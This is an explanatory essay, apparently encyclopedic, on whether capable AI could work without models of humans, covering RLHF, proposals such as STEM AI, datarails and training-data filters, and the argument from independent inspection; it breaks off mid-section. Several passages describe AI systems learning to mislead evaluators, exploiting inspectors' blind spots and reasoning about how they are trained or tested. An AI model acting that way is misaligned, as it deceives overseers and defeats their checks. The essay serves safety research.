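# Could capable AI systems be built without the ability to model humans?

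## What it means for an AI to model humans

In AI safety research, a human model is any part of an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. The most capable systems of 2026 contain a lot of information about people, because developers train them on text that people wrote and then adjust them to give answers that people like. Some researchers have asked whether a highly capable system could work without this information. Such a system might design materials or prove theorems better than any person can, yet have almost no information about the people who use it.

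People who propose building AI systems without human models do so for safety. A system that cannot predict people would have a hard time deceiving them, and people who found its work convincing would have less cause to suspect that it had shaped the work to convince them. But a useful system usually has to understand what someone is asking for, and supervisors teach it something about themselves every time they correct it. Whether capable systems could lack human models also depends on what counts as a human model, since the phrase covers several things that a system could have separately.

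### What people want and how they judge it

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gave a working definition of "human models". Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. They started from the problem that nobody can write down human values in full. Many plans for safe AI therefore have the machine learn a model of those values from evidence such as people's stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval. Kumar and Garrabrant called these human models, and also used the term for any model that imitates other aspects of human thought or behaviour, even if its builders are not trying to capture preferences.

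They then separated people's actual preferences from the procedures people use to evaluate them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins for those preferences, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. Human models belong with the procedures. One of their examples is a very accurate model that reads a description of an outcome and predicts whether people will approve of it. The model could be right every time and still be a poor guide to what people want, because people approve of many things they would reject after a longer look.

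Kumar and Garrabrant were thinking first of human models that designers deliberately build in. If a human model is defined by its function, as whatever lets a system predict people, the term also includes models that designers did not intend.

### Four senses of the phrase

In the loosest sense, modelling humans means predicting their behaviour statistically. A system that forecasts a supermarket's ice-cream sales from the weather and past receipts does this without representing customers as having thoughts.

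A more demanding kind of modelling is theory of mind, which *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes as the ability to represent the mental states of others, including their desires, beliefs and intentions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme from psychology with seven parts: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and the understanding of non-literal speech. The standard illustration is a false belief. In one story from the 2026 paper, Tom drops his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run, and while he is out Mia moves them to a desk drawer. Asked where Tom will look first, a system that tracks only the keys will answer "the drawer". To reach "the bowl" by reasoning, it has to represent where Tom believes the keys are separately from where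 they actually are.

A model of a human can be crude and still work, and it doesn't have to copy the brain. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that people understand one another without estimating anyone's neural activity, and that a model should be judged by how much it helps with prediction and planning.

A system can also know facts about psychology but be very bad at predicting what a particular person will do next. It may be able to state, for example, that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Most people, by contrast, predict their friends quite well without ever having opened a psychology textbook.

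An overseer is the person or team that judges, corrects or approves an AI system's work. Any model of these people is a model of overseers, whether it draws on statistics about which answers pass, guesses about what a reviewer has noticed, or textbook knowledge of how attention lapses. Much of the safety concern is about such models, because a system with a good psychological model could, as Kumar and Garrabrant put it, infer what mistakes its overseers might make and which loopholes they might miss. In principle, a system could model customers without modeling its overseers, but overseers are people too, and much of what is true of customers will also be true of them.

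### Built or picked up, held or used

Human models can also be explicit or implicit. Designers build explicit models on purpose, whereas a system picks up implicit ones, without anyone intending it, from data or tasks that carry traces of people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI that learns in a virtual environment generated by an algorithm is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. They think some risk remains, because even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers.

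Psychologists use the word "explicit" differently, to mean having an ability as opposed to using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines explicit theory of mind as knowing another agent's mental state, and applied theory of mind as using that knowledge to predict behaviour, foresee consequences or judge actions. Some clinical patients correctly identify what other people believe but fail to use it when predicting what those people will do. *SimpleToM* (2024), a set of test stories for language models, applies the same distinction to machines, with some questions about what a character knows and others about what the character will do or whether the behaviour was reasonable. The difference matters to anyone who wants to withhold human models from an AI system, because a system that never acts on a model of its users may still have one. Forbidding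 the system to use such a model is a much weaker measure than making sure that it has none.

### How language models come by their human models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and developers build it in two main phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes both. In pre-training, the network is given the beginning of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. Developers train it this way for the other abilities that good prediction requires. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs some grasp of long multiplication, and to continue records of chess games, it needs the rules of chess.

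A language model needs some understanding of minds to continue a story. Marks and colleagues gave an early version of Claude, which had only been pre-trained, the opening of a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior post. She does not know that David wants the post himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modelling what Linda and David believe, intend and desire, and that the same is true of continuing a politician's speech or an argument on a forum. The model learns to do this implicitly, because it is trained only to predict text and people wrote that text.

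This argument rests on what the task requires and leaves open how well any given network does it. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that mental states are harder to learn than grammar because text offers only indirect evidence about them, and that some critics still regard language models as "stochastic parrots". But even a network that relied on shallow regularities would have a human model in the statistical sense if its predictions of what people write were reasonably accurate.

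In the second phase, post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, using an explicit model of humans. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train the model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's judgements of which answer in a pair is better, and use these to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

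The usual reward model rests on a simple formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a human judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The result is very nearly a working version of Kumar and Garrabrant's yes/no approval model, and it has the weakness they describe. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective, and warns that pushing a model too hard towards a high score makes its behaviour worse.

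Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example to a mathematics problem. Because the reward doesn't depend on human approval, this method removes one source of human models, but it leaves pre-training unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for R1, a reasoning model that popularised the method, compared with 2.8 million on pre-training the underlying model. Lambert expects the share of post-training to keep growing.

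### A measure of shared information

Researchers who want to say *how much* a system has absorbed about people often reach for mutual information, a measure, in bits, of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A coin is enough to show how it works. Before seeing the result of a fair toss, an observer is one bit short of knowing it. Suppose the observer sees only a copy of the record, and the copy is wrong, at random, once in a hundred tosses. The uncertainty that remains is

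−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits,

so the coin and the copy share 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per toss.

Claude Shannon worked through this case in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. One might expect the answer to be 0.99. But the observer does not know *which* tosses the copy has wrong, and that ignorance costs something too. With one error in ten the shared information drops to 0.53 bits. With one in two it is zero: the copy still agrees with the coin half the time, but so would any other coin. (A copy that is always wrong carries the full bit, since the observer can simply reverse it.)

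The more an AI system's internal state reduces one's uncertainty about an overseer's verdict, the more information the system has taken in about the overseer. Garrabrant finds this a helpful intuition but has declined to make it the definition of modeling humans. One problem is that nobody can compute this reduction in uncertainty for a large network. The calculation needs a probability distribution over what the system and the people might have been like, and would be impractically long even with one.

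Mutual information is also too broad a test for modeling humans. A system that knows that dropped objects fall shares information with everyone who expects them to fall, though it may have learned this from physics alone. Shannon's measure also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. A long diary encrypted with a strong cipher shares most of its information with the plain text, but no one can read it without the key. Garrabrant has speculated about a "logical" mutual information that would come closer to what he means, but says that nobody yet knows what it is.

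Researchers also disagree about whether to draw a line between systems that model humans and systems that don't. Kumar and Garrabrant treated human modelling as a choice that designers should make early, either doing it very well or leaving it out. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who has debated the question with Garrabrant, thinks that treating it as a yes-or-no matter leads people to say too many false things. Any system that does something people like needs *some* information about what they like. Shah prefers to place systems on a scale from 0 to 10, and expects a system's position to depend mostly on its task, with physics near the bottom and marketing near the top. The scale is the better description, though a single number doesn't show which of the four senses of human modelling apply to a system.

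### Hard cases

Garrabrant's example of a machine without human models is a Go program. The example works for a program that learns only by playing against itself, since the only opponent it has to predict is a copy of itself. But a program that learns by predicting the next moves in games between human masters does have a human model, though a very narrow one. The task is the same in both cases and only the data differ, so the task alone does not determine whether a system models humans.

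AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structure, is an easier case. Shah cites it as an example of scientific skill that a system can acquire without learning from people how to reason. It takes a protein's sequence and predicts the shape the protein folds into. Biologists chose which proteins to study, and their choices slightly affect the training data, so the mutual information with human interests is above zero. But the system cannot predict what any biologist will think or do, so it has no human model by the functional definition, which seems right.

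A recommender that predicts which video a user will click on next models humans by design. It may not represent beliefs, desires or any other psychology, but it can still learn what holds a person's attention. If only theory of mind counted as modelling humans, this system would be excluded, even though all it does is predict and steer human behaviour. Clicks also show that how people choose can differ from what they prefer, since people click on things they later wish they had skipped.

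A system that sets painkiller doses is closer to the borderline. If it predicts only the concentration of the drug in the blood, it models the patient's body but not what the patient believes, wants or does. If it also uses patients' reports of their pain, its data include human behavior. Some patients play down their pain, and others exaggerate it because they fear being sent home too early. A system that learns to correct for this has begun to infer patients' mental states from their reports. If its goal is to reduce *reported* pain, the patient has in effect become its overseer, and it can succeed either by relieving pain or by finding some other way to make patients report less of it.

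The last case is a system that reasons about agents but has no knowledge of humans. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a small example, a network that observed artificial agents moving around simple grid worlds. Some of the agents could see only part of their surroundings. One part of the network summarised an agent's character from its past behaviour, another inferred its current mental state, and a third predicted its next actions. The network learned that an agent could hold a false belief about where things were. A later review, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), attributes this ability to the network only "to a certain extent", and cites other work in which standard networks failed to distinguish appearance from reality.

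Taken at face value, the network has a theory of mind but no human model. That may not be reassuring, because Rabinowitz and colleagues designed it to predict an unfamiliar agent after a handful of observations, and a person is also an unfamiliar agent. Nobody knows how well a skill learned in grid worlds would transfer to people. Garrabrant finds reasoning about agents in general worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and he does not know whether a system could do anything very powerful without such reasoning. Shah would want any barrier meant to stop a system from plotting against its overseers to forbid reasoning about agents in general.

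## Proposals to withhold human models

Designers can try to prevent an AI system from modeling humans by restricting what it learns from or the kinds of model it may build while it works. The published proposals use one or both of these methods. They range from deleting a few kinds of document from the training data of an otherwise ordinary language model to building a system that can barely represent a mind.

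### A short list of approved minds

The most thorough restriction comes from *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A behaviourist genie is an AI designed not to model minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The restriction applies to every sort of mind, including other AI systems and, in part, the genie itself. The genie would still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which, according to the article, would be enough for some world-changing achievements.

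Suppose such a genie designs a footbridge. It must calculate how much weight the bridge will carry and what happens when a crowd falls into step, so it needs some model of pedestrians. An approved model might treat each pedestrian as a moving weight with a certain stride. It would not cover whether people stop to enjoy the view or avoid a bridge that looks flimsy. The designers would have to answer those questions themselves.

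Arbital describes two designs. The first is a cleanly structured AI, possibly able to rewrite its own code, with a detector that sends a problem to the approved models when solving it might turn into modelling a mind. The second is an AI that runs on known algorithms and doesn't improve itself. Its designers have shaped its whole set of abilities so that it has little capacity to model people. They must still stop it from creating human models elsewhere, such as in a new program it writes.

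With the known-algorithm design, human monitors could also approve each new subject before the system may model it, and never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. The article concedes that this would take a great deal of vigilance. If the system opened a new human-modelling subject every second, monitors checking each one by hand would have to make 86,400 checks a day.

For the self-modifying design, the article lists five aims:

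- (a) to avoid "mindcrime" when modelling humans, meaning harm to a being that exists only inside a computation, such as a simulated person detailed enough to suffer;
- (b) to avoid modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations;
- (c) to avoid manipulating the programmers;
- (d) to avoid mindcrime in the system's own internal processes;
- (e) to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible.

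Only (a) and (c) concern humans specifically. A behaviourist genie therefore lacks more than just models of humans, and a developer worried only about deception could withhold less.

The article names the tools that these aims might require but gives no method for building them. The most ambitious is a "nonperson predicate", a test that passes a computation only if that computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis that the genie might consider and leave no loopholes, yet still pass enough harmless computations for the genie to think. A test that rejected everything would never pass a person, but it would also leave the genie unable to do anything. A self-modifying genie would need a second test of the same kind for its subprograms and for any changes to its own code.

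The genie would also need a class of human models that are clearly not sapient, meaning that none of them could think as a person does, and a reliable way to notice whenever it was modelling a human. That includes modelling anything people have partly affected, such as steel prices, street plans and the wording of its own instructions, which is most of what a machine on Earth could observe. Aliens are easier to exclude because nobody has seen any, so leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the genie's picture of the world. The article allows that the programmers might be a special case, with a model that captures some of their intentions but is too crude for manipulating them psychologically. The restrictions would also have to be reflectively stable, so that the genie would keep them when it examined or rewrote itself.

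Arbital acknowledges that designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie, including how to make it accept correction. The restriction would also rule out several obvious ways to teach the system what people mean, even for simple commands. And there may be no set of permitted models that is both useful and safe.

A reader commenting below the article doubts that the idea deserves attention yet. The commenter would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world became very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine a method of control that works only until the AI starts thinking about people, and argues that such a failure would suggest a deep problem that will cause trouble some other way. This second objection is strong against a designer who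 relies on the restriction alone, but weaker against the article's claim that the restriction might make the remaining safety work significantly easier.

### Training without people in the data

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant called for research into concrete approaches to building safe AI without human models, each with next steps for trying it out. They thought almost nobody was doing this. The safety work that avoided human models was mostly theoretical, such as MIRI's mathematical study of idealised agents. Practical work nearly always included a person as part of the system. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.

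They thought some technical results from this work might carry over if an independent algorithm replaced the human judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards now uses an algorithm as the judge.

Kumar and Garrabrant also listed existing safety methods that can function without human models. These include safely interruptible agents, which do not learn to resist being switched off; impact measures, which penalise a system for side effects; containment; systems with a clear formal specification; and some versions of "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. None of these methods removes a human model from a system, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that some of them make most sense for systems that do model humans. Impact measures, for instance, suit agents that act directly in the real world, and such agents will probably need to model the people in it.

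They suggested two approaches. Researchers could favor work that makes advanced AI less likely to acquire human models by default, such as training in virtual worlds generated by an algorithm. Researchers could also develop safety methods that need no human models, including ways to measure side effects and to prevent a system from exploiting flaws in its instructions. If someone built a highly capable system without human models, its developers could use these methods to make it safer without first teaching it about people.

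Kumar and Garrabrant's remark about generated worlds compares likelihoods. They offered no experiment to support it and did not say what a system raised in such a world could do. They conceded that it is hard to see how to use a system without human models well. Someone with a machine that proves theorems, for instance, still has to turn what people want into theorems without help from a system that understands those wants. They also conceded that modelling humans might be the best way to achieve high performance on some tasks, because the parts of human thinking worth copying may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

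The following year, Hubinger (2020) described a more definite design, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, citing Kumar and Garrabrant for the reasons to want one. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a network, to make sure that the model wasn't thinking about anything outside its "sandbox" of technical problems. The choice of data limits what the model learns directly, and the inspection is meant to catch anything else it works out for itself, such as that somebody must be setting the problems.

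STEM AI would still do technical work such as protein folding or developing nanotechnology. Hubinger judges each proposal partly on "outer alignment", which is whether people would like a model that really was trying to achieve its training objective. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test. In the limit, he argues, the best solvers of technical problems would have goals that put them at odds with humans, because acquiring resources and avoiding interference help with almost any task.

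Hubinger's hope rests on "inner alignment", which concerns the goals the trained model actually has. If the developers' checks kept harmful goals from arising in practice, STEM AI could still be safe overall. He thinks leaving out human models could make this significantly easier because, in his view, modelling an agent such as a human makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

He also found that the sandbox has a gap, because a model that considers only technical problems could still create other models that consider something else. Suppose it is given the abstract problem of designing a better learning algorithm. If someone runs the resulting algorithm on ordinary data, the new system learns about people even though the old one never did. Hubinger proposes two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from containing any internal process that searches for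 ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such processes but make sure that they are "myopic", so that they produce each output to meet a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. Neither remedy has anything to do with humans, so a STEM AI would need general methods for controlling goals as well as a restricted training set. Hubinger says it is unclear what the right method would be.

The boundary of the training set is unclear. The word "abstract" presumably excludes most of psychology, but Hubinger doesn't say whether neuroscience, medicine or epidemiology would be included. He accepts that STEM AI could not help to align other AI systems with people, and suggests that developers might partly make up for this by using it to develop technologies such as whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. But a working emulation of a human brain would be the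 most complete human model anyone could build. Restricting the academic subjects in the training set therefore doesn't by itself prevent a system from modelling humans.

### A legal ban on certain subjects

Martin Skladany, a professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes a legal requirement to keep two subjects, one of them neuroscience, out of AI training data in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (*Noema*, 20 November 2025). He calls his proposal "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit what a chatbot may say. Guardrails leave the dangerous material in the model and depend on developers to foresee every trick for extracting it. Skladany thinks it is simpler to review the data before training and remove the material.

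Skladany proposes that lawmakers prohibit developers from training AI systems on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The excluded behavioural economics would include loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears) and the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in another way. For example, a patient may accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but refuse it when told that it kills 10%. The excluded neuroscience would cover how brain regions interact and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany expects the list to grow, and suggests research on child development as a relatively uncontroversial addition. Apart from these gaps in its training data, the result would be an ordinary chatbot.

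For enforcement, Skladany would require developers to verify that they left the material out, submit documents showing how, and disclose a random sample of their training data for inspection. Governments could also try to "jailbreak" finished models (trick them into revealing forbidden content) and offer bounties to outside hackers who succeed. To cover other countries, he suggests an eventual treaty. He also thinks foreign developers would probably comply with an American law to keep access to the American market, though he considers such a law unlikely under President Trump.

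Random sampling would be better at catching carelessness than at catching small leaks. If one document in 100,000 broke the ban, an inspector who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 10% chance of finding a violation.

Skladany would let some limited systems for medical and public health research, as well as specialised educational tools, use the banned material in specific contexts, provided that a firewall separated them from other AI programs, the internet and other training data. He concedes that datarails would not stop all manipulation and that some companies and governments would ignore them. He also concedes that an AI might discover human weaknesses by itself from the way people communicate, but treats this as a future possibility that shouldn't delay action now.

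That last concession matters more than he allows. Language models already learn about people mainly from ordinary text, as Marks and colleagues argued in their account of pre-training. Advertisements, sales scripts and the quarrels in novels all use framing and loss aversion without naming them. A model that had never seen a paper on loss aversion could still learn from these which sentence makes a customer sign. Skladany points out that China's internet censors have removed discussion of whole concepts, including the events at Tiananmen. But removing discussion of loss aversion would leave the many examples of it in texts about other subjects. Datarails would remove textbook psychology but leave most of a model's skill at predicting people. The proposed jailbreak tests would miss that skill if they only check whether a model can recite the banned research.

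### Leaving out texts about AI

Other recent proposals are narrower still and concern what a language model reads about AI systems and the people who train and test them.

An earlier post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, describes a trade-off in which an AI that knows nothing is safe but useless. It argues that, starting from current training data, developers could gain a lot of safety with almost no loss of general ability by removing documents that could teach a model about its own workings or about how people detect and counter a misaligned AI. The crudest version would drop the main alignment discussion websites and the online archive where machine-learning researchers post their papers. The post acknowledges that developers could be much more selective about what they remove in practice.

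*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment with a filter of this broad kind. The researchers wanted to find out whether reading about AI makes a model behave better or worse. They searched their data for keywords and patterns that indicate discussion of AI, and replaced each document they removed with a random one from the rest. They chose to delete too much rather than miss anything. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data and 7.88% of the data for "midtraining", a stage between pre-training and post-training. Models trained on the filtered data scored about as well on tests of general ability as the other models, but the researchers thought the filter too blunt for commercial models.

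Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, later described the improvement in behaviour as modest. Adding artificial texts about well-behaved AI helped far more, so the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

The newest version is from Geodesic Research, a British safety organisation where O'Brien also works. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026), posted on 26 November, suggests that developers should remove details of specific training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms from the pre-training data of potentially dangerous models. This is meant to reduce "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people are training or testing it instead of just doing the task. The post cites a report that the model GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions might affect its later behaviour through training, and evidence that another model,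 Mythos 5.2, could reason in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces some behaviours over others.

A model trained without these details would still learn about people and about AI in general. Cam is confident that the filter would be somewhat useful, but says the reasons rely heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before formally recommending it. In a related experiment, O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic and Redwood Research trained language models from scratch with and without information useful for subverting safety measures. The filtered models had much less of that knowledge but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

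These filters remove information about the procedures a system's overseers follow, but not the system's knowledge of human psychology. A model that had never read about a particular test could still guess that a cautious company would run such a test, and that the people running it might be tired or in a hurry. The filters are much easier to try than STEM AI, because developers can apply them to the language models they already build.

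### Withholding goals instead

LawZero, a research organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes nearly the opposite approach. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system meant to explain everything people observe, including human behaviour, and to make predictions without preferring any outcome. They say an agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", which are the actions available to it. They pursue intelligence while trying to limit goals and affordances.

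Text by people is full of purposes and errors, and an ordinary language model learns to reproduce both. Fornasiere and colleagues would begin by rewriting the training data so that every claim has a source attached. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person said so at a certain time, which is true even though the claim is false. More flat-Earth texts, they write, would then only sharpen the system's understanding of the people who believe in a flat Earth. This safety measure would therefore improve the system's model of humans.

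Training would also follow a rule that Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance, under which the system never receives any signal about what its predictions led to in the world. If many people believe a forecast of a bank run, for example, they may withdraw their money and make it come true. A system rewarded for such successes during training could learn to choose predictions for their effects. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "how likely would this event be if you gave that answer?" They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make sure the system evaluates such questions accurately.

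The Scientist AI has two parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, some of which may be misleading, and a neutral estimator judges how probable they are. The generator can do only what the estimator approves. The designers also hope to use the system as a guardrail for other AI agents by asking it whether a proposed action would harm humans. A behaviourist genie or a STEM AI would be poorly equipped to answer that, because whether an action harms people often depends on what they do and want.

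LawZero plans one restriction on human models, which limits what users can learn from them. A public version would refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug, but the system would keep the knowledge. The programme is still under way, and its designers are testing the parts separately at increasing scale.

The two approaches would fail in different ways. If the Scientist AI acquired an unintended goal during training, it could use its detailed understanding of people to pursue that goal. If a STEM AI developed harmful goals, as Hubinger expects the best ones would in the limit, its safety would depend on how little it knew about people.

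The table compares the proposals by the four senses of modelling humans. "Withheld" describes the aim, whether or not anyone could achieve it.

| Proposal | Statistical prediction of behaviour | Theory of mind | Facts about psychology | Models of overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist genie | Only through approved models | Withheld beyond approved models | Mostly withheld | Withheld, except perhaps some of the programmers' intentions |
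| The 2019 call for research | Withheld as far as possible | Withheld as far as possible | Withheld as far as possible | Withheld as far as possible |
| STEM AI | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, if the training set leaves out the sciences of brain and behaviour | Withheld |
| Datarails | Kept | Kept | Behavioural economics and neuroscience withheld | Kept |
| Filter for all texts about AI | Kept | Kept | Kept | Written accounts of how people build and test AI withheld |
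| Filter for texts about tests and oversight | Kept | Kept | Kept | Details of specific procedures withheld |
| Scientist AI | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

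## The argument from independent checking

People who check an AI system's work often have little evidence of its quality beyond whether it looks right to them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that people's approval is better evidence when the system has no information about those people. They want what they call an independent audit, a check by a judge whose reactions did not shape the system's output.

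### A transit system for a new city

In their example, a very capable AI system has to design mass transit for a new city. Its developers are not completely sure that they have made it safe, but are confident enough to try it. They run it in a sandbox on data about an invented city, then on data about stranger cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and measurements to support it. Should the developers now run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes? Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more readily if the system had no human model. Their argument has four premises:

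1. What inspectors approve of sometimes differs from what people actually want.
2. The inspectors have only human judgement to go on, with no separate measure of what people want.
3. A system that models humans can fit its designs to the inspectors' judgement as well as to the transit problem.
4. Bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good designs.

A transit design can look better than it is. For example, a timetable might allow ninety seconds for a change of trains that takes four minutes with a pram, and an inspector looking at a tidy map could miss this. A system could also produce excellent designs that look poor, but inspectors would reject those, so the mistakes that get through are the ones that make a design look better than it is.

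People also prefer not to be fooled, so a perfect model of their preferences would include this preference. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that the developers would then rely heavily on the system having learned it correctly and acting on it.

The third premise is awkward for their own transit example, because passengers are people. They concede that the problem is hard even to specify without modelling humans. Still, a model of when commuters travel undermines an inspection less than a model of what inspectors overlook.

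They offer no evidence for the fourth premise, and state it conditionally: developers should expect to be fooled to the extent that bad designs that look good are easier to make. How much easier they are to make depends on the task. When a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing, however much its author knows about mathematicians.

### What a pass is worth

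Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that one design in ten is good, and that good designs pass inspection 90% of the time. If the system has no human model, suppose that bad designs pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 bad ones. The probability that a passing design is good is

90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose that the system has learned what inspectors like, and that its bad designs pass half the time. There are still 90 good designs among those that pass, but now there are 450 bad ones, so the probability falls to

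90 / (90 + 450) ≈ 0.17.

The inspectors could have assumed 0.10 without looking at anything, so the inspection has told them very little.

This comparison holds the share of good designs fixed, which favours the system without human models. A system that understands passengers might design better transit. If 53% of its designs were good, a design that passed inspection would again have a 0.67 probability of being good, even if half the bad ones also passed. The argument shows that human models can make an inspection less informative, but whether they make the final design worse also depends on how good the designs were before inspection.

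Adding inspectors may not help much either. A comment below the post describes three safety measures, each with a 60% chance of working in an accident. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 94% (1 − 0.4³). If they always fail together, the chance is still only 60%. Similarly, three inspectors with identical blind spots would catch no more bad designs than one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also state the argument in terms of mutual information, saying that human modelling increases the information that a system's outputs share with the inspectors' judgement. This measure is again too broad, because it also counts the information shared when competent inspectors respond to quality. The problem is features that sway the verdict without affecting quality, such as a handsome map.

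### Studying past exams

They compare the problem to an exam. If a student studies the subject, the mark is a fairly good guide to what the student knows. If the student studies past papers instead, the mark measures skill at passing exams, and the higher it is, the less it reflects knowledge of the subject. The subject stands for what people actually want, the past papers for the human model, and the exam for the inspection.

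Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Approval is a reasonable guide to quality when designs haven't been selected for it. Under strong selection for approval, more of a design's appeal can come from features that do nothing for passengers.

Examiners can at least keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) recently tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts held back from an existing safety suite. Hardware checks let AVERI and Google approve the code before the encrypted prompts and model weights entered a secure area of Google's computers. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results, and it gave Google a confidential report.

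Such a procedure makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the exam, but it can't remove what the model has already learned about examiners in general. A student who has never seen the exam may still know that examiners like confident prose and get tired towards the end of the pile.

### Selection by rejection

Withholding human models would not make the audit completely independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. When inspectors find a flaw, the developers will probably reject the design, debug the system and run it again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the inspectors fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this selection "outer-loop optimisation" because it happens outside the system, in the developers' work.

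Suppose that a system can produce only bad designs, each with a 5% chance of passing. Its first design will probably fail. But if the developers try ten independent designs, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence that the system works than a pass on the first. Debugging may add to the problem, because it changes the system in response to what the inspectors noticed. If they reject a network because the drawings show a crowded platform, a repair might relieve the crowding, or it might only stop the crowding from appearing in the drawings.

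Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than selection inside the system because it acts less often. Ten inspections produce ten verdicts, and a bare yes or no carries at most one bit of information about the inspectors, though a written explanation can carry much more. A system with an accurate model of the inspectors could check every design it considers against that model before showing anyone anything. If it considered 100 bad designs, each with the same 5% chance of passing independently of the others, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would pass. This is a difference of degree, so a company that debugged its system thousands of times against the same inspectors could lose much of the benefit of leaving human models out.

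### Training for approval

Charlie Steiner, who writes independently about how AI could learn human values, points out in *How to solve deception and still fail* (2023) that a system can become good at winning approval without "thinking manipulative thoughts". An optimisation process that rewards convincing output could be enough.

Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, describes a formal version of the problem in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview. Emmons and his colleagues define "deceptive inflation" by two conditions, one of which is that an evaluator overestimates what a system has achieved by more than they would if the system acted optimally according to people's real preferences. The comparison is useful because an evaluator who sees only part of what happens might overrate even an ideal system.

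Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training for approval has this effect on real people. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, small and weak by 2026 standards. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning.

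For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different AI systems, and the other imitated people's judgements of arguments about passages like these. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators usually wrote a couple of simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59, against 0.63).

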